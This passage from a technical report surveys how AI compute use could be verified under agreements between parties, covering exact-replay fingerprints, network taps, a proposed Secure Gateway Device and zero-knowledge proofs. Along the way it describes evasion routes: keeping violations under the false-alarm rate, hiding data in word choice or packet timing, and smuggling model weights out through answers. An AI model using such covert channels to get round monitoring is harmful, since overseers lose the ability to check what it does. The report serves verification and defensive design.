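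2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

or 3.8 EFLOP. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that a model of this size would need for one day's traffic on OpenRouter. The rule leaves out part of the attention calculation, which becomes significant for long texts.

To finish in one day, the verifier would need to perform 44 trillion operations per second. A large AMD server CPU has a peak speed of 27 trillion, and Cankaya assumes that it sustains 60% of this, so three CPUs would be enough. The paper's upper estimate, for 500 batches with 100,000 tokens per sequence, is 640 EFLOP and 275 CPUs. But that estimate assumes full peak speed. At the 60% used for the lower estimate, the verifier would need about 460 CPUs.

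Both estimates are for ordinary arithmetic. Cankaya expects emulating the GPU's reduction order to raise them at least tenfold, to about 30 CPUs for the smaller audit and 4,600 for the larger. The paper's conclusion that "tens to hundreds of CPUs" would suffice therefore fits the smaller audit but not the larger.

Even a factor of ten may be optimistic. At the speed Badash and colleagues measured on an Apple processor, completing the smaller audit in a day would take more than 15,000 such computers. This figure is not a forecast, because their program is only a baseline and they ran it on a much smaller processor. But it shows that auditing by emulation with modest computing power depends on software that nobody has yet written. A verifier that owns the declared type of GPU can avoid the problem by replaying the sample on that GPU.

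Zero-knowledge proofs might take less compute than slow emulation. According to Cankaya's draft, the existing system zkLLM needs about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, about 30 GPUs could produce 3,200 proofs a day. But zkLLM works with integers and does not reproduce the GPU's rounding, so its proofs provide no evidence for the setup claim. It is not yet known whether a proof can include exact emulation with an acceptable amount of compute.

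### False alarms and intent

Cankaya's draft distinguishes several kinds of failed check. If the prover cannot supply the data behind a hash, or supplies data that doesn't match it, the prover fails outright. If the data match but the replay gives different numbers, the prover may have declared the wrong settings or run a different job, or a technical fault may have occurred. If the two parties' replay computers give different results from each other, that needs a separate investigation.

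Honest provers will sometimes fail a replay. A bit can flip in memory, as Alves and colleagues found on a machine without error correction, or an engineer can update a library without recording the change. A reader of the draft objected that bit-exact replay requires the whole software stack to give repeatable results, and that any new version can silently break this. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal for inference. The reader accepted this but still objected for training. Even for inference, an unrecorded update can make every later replay fail.

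Rare errors add up when a verifier checks thousands of records a day. Suppose, for illustration, that one honest record in 10,000 fails. With 3,200 checks a day, the verifier would see a mismatch about every three days. A prover that falsified 0.1% of its records would cause about three more mismatches a day, which the verifier would soon notice. If it falsified only 0.01%, mismatches would double, and the verifier might need a month to be confident that anything had changed.

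Cankaya argues for random sampling on the grounds that a prover that wants to stay undetected must avoid being caught even once. This argument holds only if a mismatch reliably indicates cheating. The same reader pointed out that a prover could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. The reader was objecting to the use of AI agents to judge whether customers had used a model for permitted purposes, and such agents would probably make many more mistakes than a replay. But the objection applies to any check that honest provers sometimes fail. The draft acknowledges that excusing mismatches as malfunctions weakens deterrence, while treating every bug as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

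Exact replay gives the verifier good ways to look for the cause of a mismatch. The verifier can repeat the replay to rule out a temporary fault on its side. It can also try other settings, such as an earlier library version or a different batch size. If one of them matches in every bit, the verifier has found a setup that explains the record. The pattern of failures also helps, since a bit flip typically affects a single record and a missed update affects all later ones from the same servers.

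A hash alone doesn't show how far apart two results are. If the prover also stored a short projection of the tensor, as in Activation-DiFR, the verifier could measure the distance. A large distance would suggest different weights rather than a different reduction order. Comparing the output text would be much less informative. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing only the GPU type, GPU count and batch size could alter the length of a reasoning model's answers by up to 9,000 tokens.

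Finding the cause of a mismatch does not establish intent. Suppose a record gives a batch size of 32, but the replay matches only at 48. The verifier has good evidence that the record is wrong, but a logging error and an attempt to hide 16 requests would produce the same fingerprint. To distinguish them, the verifier would have to ask for the missing requests or look for similar errors elsewhere in the prover's records.

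Such requests are risky for the prover because each investigation may expose confidential information. A dishonest verifier could even trigger faults deliberately, because whether a check fails can transmit one bit of secret data. Cankaya therefore recommends that the parties agree on a maximum fault rate, test the system to learn which false alarms are typical, and settle in advance how much the prover must disclose at each stage of an investigation. Cankaya does not specify these stages in the draft and asks readers for a procedure that both sides could accept.

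## Combining fingerprints with monitoring of network traffic

A replay can test only the records that the prover supplies, and a match doesn't show when the computation ran or what else the chips were doing. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a link, can provide some of this evidence. If taps cover every link between a cluster and the outside world, the verifier receives a hash of all traffic in and out and knows when it passed. If the prover then omits a request from its records, the records won't account for some of the hashed traffic. The times when a prompt arrives and its answer leaves also show roughly when the computation ran, provided the cluster did not already have the prompt.

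Hashes of traffic do not show how the chips produced the outputs, so an operator could run a forbidden model and attribute its answers to a permitted one. The verifier therefore picks some of the hashed traffic and reruns the declared model on the recorded inputs to check whether it produces the recorded outputs.

### Where to place the taps

A data centre has several networks. Links at its edge carry prompts, answers and administrators' logins. Inside, a storage network connects the chips to stored files, and a much faster compute network connects the chips to one another. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, estimates the cost of tapping each network.

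| Network | What crosses it | What taps could record | Share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Prompts, answers, logins | Hashes of everything | under 0.01% |
| Storage | Model weights, training data, checkpoints | Probably hashes of everything | about 0.3–0.5% |
| Compute (optical links) | Activations, gradients, stored attention values | Random samples | about 0.2–1.5% |

Tapping the edge is cheap because text takes up little space. A unit of 256 NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs can generate about 385,000 tokens per second. Even if the server wraps every token in a 250-byte message, as a common streaming format does, the unit sends about 96 megabytes per second, which a cheap network card can handle. The total for 200,000 GPUs is about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya allows for 100 times as much, since other traffic also crosses the edge, and estimates that the hardware would cost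 $885,000, mostly for 150 reprogrammable chips (FPGAs). A comparable data centre, xAI's Colossus 1, cost about $9.3 billion. The estimate leaves out development, installation, guards and the computers for the replay. The actual mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre is still an open question.

Internal taps are harder to build and easier for traffic to bypass. Nearby chips can exchange data without using the higher levels of the network. Google's largest groups of chips contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so an entire frontier training run could finish without crossing a tap if the taps were only between groups. Chips in many racks communicate over copper cables, which a simple optical splitter cannot tap. Tapping copper would require the cooperation of chip manufacturers and probably at least a year of preparation. Because these copper-connected groups are growing, Cankaya expects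 taps at the edge and on the storage network to become relatively more important.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Each side has reason to distrust a tap the other built. The verifier's tap could leak the prover's secrets, and the prover's tap could omit traffic. A chip that both sides trust would solve this, but researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering the circuit layout. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

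Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a Secure Gateway Device that does not need such a chip. Nobody has tested the design in hardware. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They write that the design still needs empirical validation.

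Requests normally reach a data centre encrypted, and a gateway near the entrance decrypts them. The device sits between this gateway and the internal network, so it can hash readable text. Answers take the same route in reverse. If the operator also encrypts its internal links, the device hashes the encrypted data, and the prover keeps the keys so that an evaluation facility can decrypt the data later.

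Every network packet consists of a payload, which is the content, and headers with information such as port and sequence numbers. The device hashes only the payloads, in groups of a fixed number of packets. The sender can choose some header fields freely and could hide a message in them, so the device overwrites these fields. Some of the new values have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess a connection's sequence numbers may be able to hijack it. If either party chose the values, though, it could use them to send a message itself. The two parties therefore generate them by a coin-flip protocol. The prover picks a random number p, the verifier picks a random number v, and both commit to their choices before revealing them. The device then uses

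r = p ⊕ v

where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If at least one party chose at random, r is random too. The parties prepare these numbers in bulk, so no packet has to wait for one.

The timing of packets could also carry a message. To prevent this, the device collects packets and forwards them on a fixed schedule. The researchers estimate that it holds packets for up to 10 milliseconds and that generating a token takes about 30 milliseconds.

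Optical splitters let the prover and verifier check each other's processors. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light continues into each. It contains no electronics, and both parties can inspect it under a microscope. The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and a splitter on its output gives the prover a copy of everything it sends. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that the verifier's processor sent nothing else. A second processor, supplied by the prover, retransmits the hashes to remove any signal hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter gives the verifier's processor a copy of the retransmitted hashes, so that it can check that they are unchanged.

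Much of the technology already exists. The German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to capture and timestamp trading data, and researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a network switch to clean headers and timing. But in those cases, one party trusts the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect demonstrating a version that both parties check to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

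### From one request to a verdict

The system overview describes how a complete verification system would use such taps. For a single request to a chatbot, the process would be as follows:

1. The tap hashes the packets of the prompt on their way in and those of the answer on their way out, together with everything else on the link. It cannot tell where one request ends and another begins.
2. Both parties receive the hashes and note the time. The tap does not send timestamps of its own, because their last digits could hide a message.
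3. The prover stores the traffic behind the hashes and writes a manifest, an index that lists which hashes belong to which request.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends its selection over a one-way link to an isolated evaluation facility.
5. The prover supplies the stored traffic, the manifest entries and the declared settings. Computers in the facility hash the traffic again, compare the results with the original hashes and reassemble the request.
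6. The computers run the declared model on the prompt, using the batch size and other settings that exact replay needs, and compare the result with the recorded answer.
7. They check whether the request complied with the agreement, for example whether the model was on a list of permitted ones.
8. If they all reach the same verdict, the facility releases a short report. When there is no problem, the report may contain only the hashes that the verifier selected.

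The check stops early if data is missing or mismatched in step 5, if the replay gives a different result in step 6, or if the computers disagree in step 8. In the last case, no report leaves the facility.

An example from Cankaya and colleagues shows why the manifest is necessary. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet contains one token, and the server sends one answer of 120 tokens followed by another of 70. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To reproduce that hash, the facility needs both prompts and both answers.

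Covering more packets with each hash means fewer hashes to store but more work for each check. With one hash per month, the facility would have to replay a month of traffic for each check. On a busy link, even a small group can be inconvenient to check, because 150 consecutive packets could belong to 150 different answers.

The prover has to store much more than the verifier. If 100,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens per second, at 200 bytes per token, a year of outgoing traffic comes to about 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for a single copy would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would need 200 petabytes to store a separate hash of every packet, or 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets. These are upper limits, since the prover could compress the data or store only the tokens and recreate the standard text around them.

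### Linking the traffic to the arithmetic

A tap at the edge of the facility captures tokens but no activation tensors. It therefore provides only limited evidence for the setup claim, because different setups often produce the same text. To use the fingerprint, the verifier also needs a commitment to some of the intermediate numbers.

The way to get a fingerprint that takes fewer resources is for the prover to add a hash or a short projection of a late activation tensor to its records. The prover has to commit to this evidence before it learns which requests the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could wait for the selection and then compute the few tensors it needs on the declared chip. Sending the tensor's hash through the tap together with the answer would commit the prover to both at the same time.

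Combining fingerprints with traffic monitoring works best with bit-exact replay, because the facility can then recompute the tensor and check every bit of the hash. If the replay is only approximate, even an honest prover's hash will not match, so a dishonest prover could send any 32 bytes in its place. The prover would have to send a projection instead, and the facility could not verify the projection's last digits.

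The alternative is to tap the internal links that carry the tensors. The evidence would then not depend on the prover's report, but the traffic is too large to store in full. If the taps stored only hashes, the prover would have to recreate a tensor bit for bit to answer a challenge, which Cankaya considers possible but speculative. The taps could instead sample a few tensors and store those.

Network taps make it harder to imitate a chip. A fingerprint alone cannot rule out that the prover computed the numbers on a different machine. But if inspectors know which chips are in the facility and every link is tapped, the numbers must have come from those chips or arrived through a tap. If they arrived through a tap, the prover has to explain the incoming traffic. This argument can fail because the Secure Gateway Device does not limit hidden messages entering the data centre.

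Exact replay in turn strengthens the taps. A prover could hide data in the choice of words in its answers, and an approximate replay cannot detect this completely. The bound from Rinberg and colleagues leaves about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a prover could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days, assuming that the cluster is fully occupied and the prover controls every answer. They estimate that a prover could transmit only about 1,000 bits per day by faking hardware failures at the normal rate. Hidden data in the answers is therefore by far the largest leak in the design until exact replay is available. They also suggest that the gateway could choose each token from about 50 scores that the server sends, and add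 enough noise to drown out the rounding differences. The server would then have to wait for the gateway at every token, but only for microseconds.

### Keeping the prover's data secret

A hash conceals its input only if nobody can guess that input. If each hash covered a single token in a standard message, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look up the answer. With n tokens per hash, the number of possibilities grows to 200,000ⁿ. A chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ of them in a month, which is enough for

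log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(200,000) ≈ 3.9 tokens

Real text is more predictable than this. If only 1,000 continuations are plausible at each point, the limit rises to about seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens per message or computing each hash over more packets, such as 100. Using more packets per hash seems safer, because a verifier could use a language model to try the most likely texts first.

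Replay is riskier because the computers that perform it need the prompts, answers and model weights in readable form. The first choice in the system overview is an isolated facility inside the prover's data centre, with at least three small clusters that use different hardware, software and suppliers. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another and an outside party the third. Splitters send the same inputs to all three, and nothing leaves the facility until their outputs agree. The prover receives a copy of everything that leaves.

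Because the clusters differ, exact replay would require either an emulator that reproduces the declared chip's rounding or GPUs of the declared type supervised by a small trusted device.

The facility has to meet a stricter standard of secrecy than the data centre around it. A hidden channel of a few bits per second out of the data centre may not be useful to the prover. But in the facility, the verifier can program machines that have access to model weights and customer data, so even a few leaked bits could matter. The facility might need only three server racks, though, which are easier to guard than a data centre. One precedent from arms control is CIVET, which analyses radiation measurements from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed, although its calculation is much simpler than a language model's.

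The parties would also have to decide how many facilities to build. If every data centre had its own, confidential data would not have to leave the site, but it could leak from more places. A shared facility would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its data there securely.

### Proofs in place of replay

With zero-knowledge proofs, no computer under the verifier's control would need access to the data. The system overview treats them as a second option, in case they become practical. In one day, 100 GPUs running zkLLM, the integer-based system mentioned earlier, could prove enough requests to a 13-billion-parameter model to make the verifier 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false, if every proof succeeded. For a model 100 times as large, each proof would take about ten times as long.

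Lim and Yong (2026) report proving times for a larger model in *Seal, Then Sample*. Their system, published on 22 September, divides a language model into chunks and commits to the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next. It then proves the first chunk, the last chunk and a random selection of the others. The table gives CPU proving times, excluding the time needed to run the model.

| Model | Chunks proved | Proving time | Verification time |
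|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 7 of 47 | 277 s | 1.7 s |
| TinyLlama | 47 of 47 | 1,256 s | 17.7 s |
| Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 | 1,259 s | 46.3 s |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, integer arithmetic took 97.4% of the total time, which implies about 13 hours for a text of at most eight tokens. The three randomly chosen chunks would include a particular false chunk with a probability of 3/161, or 1.9%. The verifier would need 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of selecting the false chunk at least once.

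Proving time depends mainly on the number of weights, so Lim and Yong could prove twelve short requests to TinyLlama together in 182 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for one. But all twelve share the same random selection of chunks, so they do not count as twelve independent audits. The prover must also be unable to predict or influence the selection, so the random numbers must come from an outside source after the prover has made its commitment. The software supports this, but the timed runs did not use it.

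These proofs cover fixed-point arithmetic, in which the computer represents fractions as whole numbers on a fixed scale. The fixed-point model and the floating-point reference agreed on the most probable next token at only about 85% of positions in a standard test text. As the researchers point out, a proof that the fixed-point model gives a certain answer is therefore not evidence that a floating-point computation took place. The proofs are also not zero-knowledge, since they may reveal information about the weights and activations. The system shows that sampled proofs are possible for a large model, but it could not yet replace an isolated replay.

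### A proposal for frontier training

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose combining zero-knowledge proofs with taps on the links between servers. They aim to prove the floating-point arithmetic itself.

Before training, the company publishes a hash that fixes the model's architecture, the training data and the initial weights. At every training step, its GPUs hash six tensors in each layer, while network taps hash the data that the servers exchange. Without the taps, all the hashes would come from the company, which could invent consistent records of a run that never happened.

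When an auditor selects a step, the company reruns it on its GPUs from stored weights and passes the intermediate numbers to a proof program. The program checks that they match the earlier hashes and recomputes a random sample of them. Because it doesn't repeat the whole step, the proof takes roughly 100,000 times less work. For most matrix multiplications, the sample consists of 4,605 entries of the result. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

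0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

Small changes are much harder to detect. If one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the same formula gives a 37% chance of detection.

The proofs cover bfloat16 products added up in 32 bits. A zero-knowledge proof can handle only whole numbers, so the program splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and fraction and checks that these follow the rounding rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe this as proving the computation the GPU actually performed. However, the circuit behind their cost estimates adds one product at a time and rounds to the nearest value, as IEEE 754 prescribes. NVIDIA's tensor cores do neither, so an honest company's results would often fail the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as an open problem that each type of GPU adds and rounds differently and needs its own circuit. Measurements like those of Khattak and Mikaitis could supply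 the rules for each GPU, but the cost estimates do not cover these rules.

The commitments and deterministic kernels would add an estimated 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. This estimate excludes runs that use tensor parallelism, for which existing deterministic settings reduce the speed of communication between chips by 64–89%. Proving one training step would require an estimated 2.6 × 10¹³ elementary checks, which would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours at the speed the researchers assume.

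It is also difficult to match the traffic to the tensors. NCCL, the NVIDIA library that GPUs use to exchange data, divides tensors in ways that depend on its settings and often sends partial sums. The bytes on a link may therefore not correspond to any part of a tensor that the company has hashed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest using a modified version of NCCL with a documented format, adding a software layer that gives the tap a standardised copy, or asking NVIDIA for a verifiable mode. None of these would let the taps capture traffic between GPUs in the same server.

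The backward pass is the greatest uncertainty. According to the researchers, nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in floating-point arithmetic. They want to try this first on a model with about a million parameters, and if it proves impossible, they will have to redesign the protocol. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. It would cover the initial training of dense models, but not mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. Hardware faults are another complication, because a run of this size could contain between 100 and 1,000 undetected errors that look like tampering.

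### Conditions for the system to work

Every design that relies on taps assumes that no untapped link leads out of the monitored area. The verifier has to look for extra cables and also consider radio signals and power lines. The system overview aims to keep such channels below a few kilobits per second, because eliminating them is probably impossible. Inspectors also have to confirm that the taps are on the right cables and that the splitters contain no electronics. How to install the verifier's devices securely and supply them with power is still an open question.

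The prover's records have to cover everything that crosses the edge, including logins, file transfers and the messages that coordinate the servers, as well as prompts and answers. Any traffic the prover cannot explain could contain hidden results. Nobody has published how much of the traffic other than prompts and answers an operator could explain by recomputing it.

A prover that stores all its traffic can hash it again. To save space by regenerating the traffic instead, it has to reproduce every byte in the same order, but ordinary operating systems do not always divide the same data into packets in the same way. Hashing only the payloads, as the Secure Gateway Device does, removes part of this problem. The system overview mentions a forthcoming publication on network software that produces identical packets on every run.

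Even perfect taps at the edge do not prevent hidden work whose results stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device only makes it difficult to get the results out, and a hidden job that needs to report only a yes or no can use a very slow channel. The verifier would have to combine the taps with estimates of how busy the chips were, or with memory challenges, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at short notice. A machine that has used the space for something else has to fetch the data from elsewhere, which takes longer. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, compared with one or two microseconds for memory in another server. No one has yet shown that a verifier can measure this difference over a data-centre network.

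An engineering team at Amodo Design is running early experiments on memory wiping and is studying whether optical splitters work at the speeds of modern internal links. For a first pilot of the taps, Cankaya recommends a small system that handles only inference.

The taps also cover only data centres the verifier knows about. One reader of the system overview objected that two states would need a reliable way to track chips, since a government could otherwise build a secret site. Another argued that the burden of exact replay would encourage operators to move important work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya agrees that undeclared sites are a very important problem but leaves it outside the design, because it probably needs political solutions more than technical ones.
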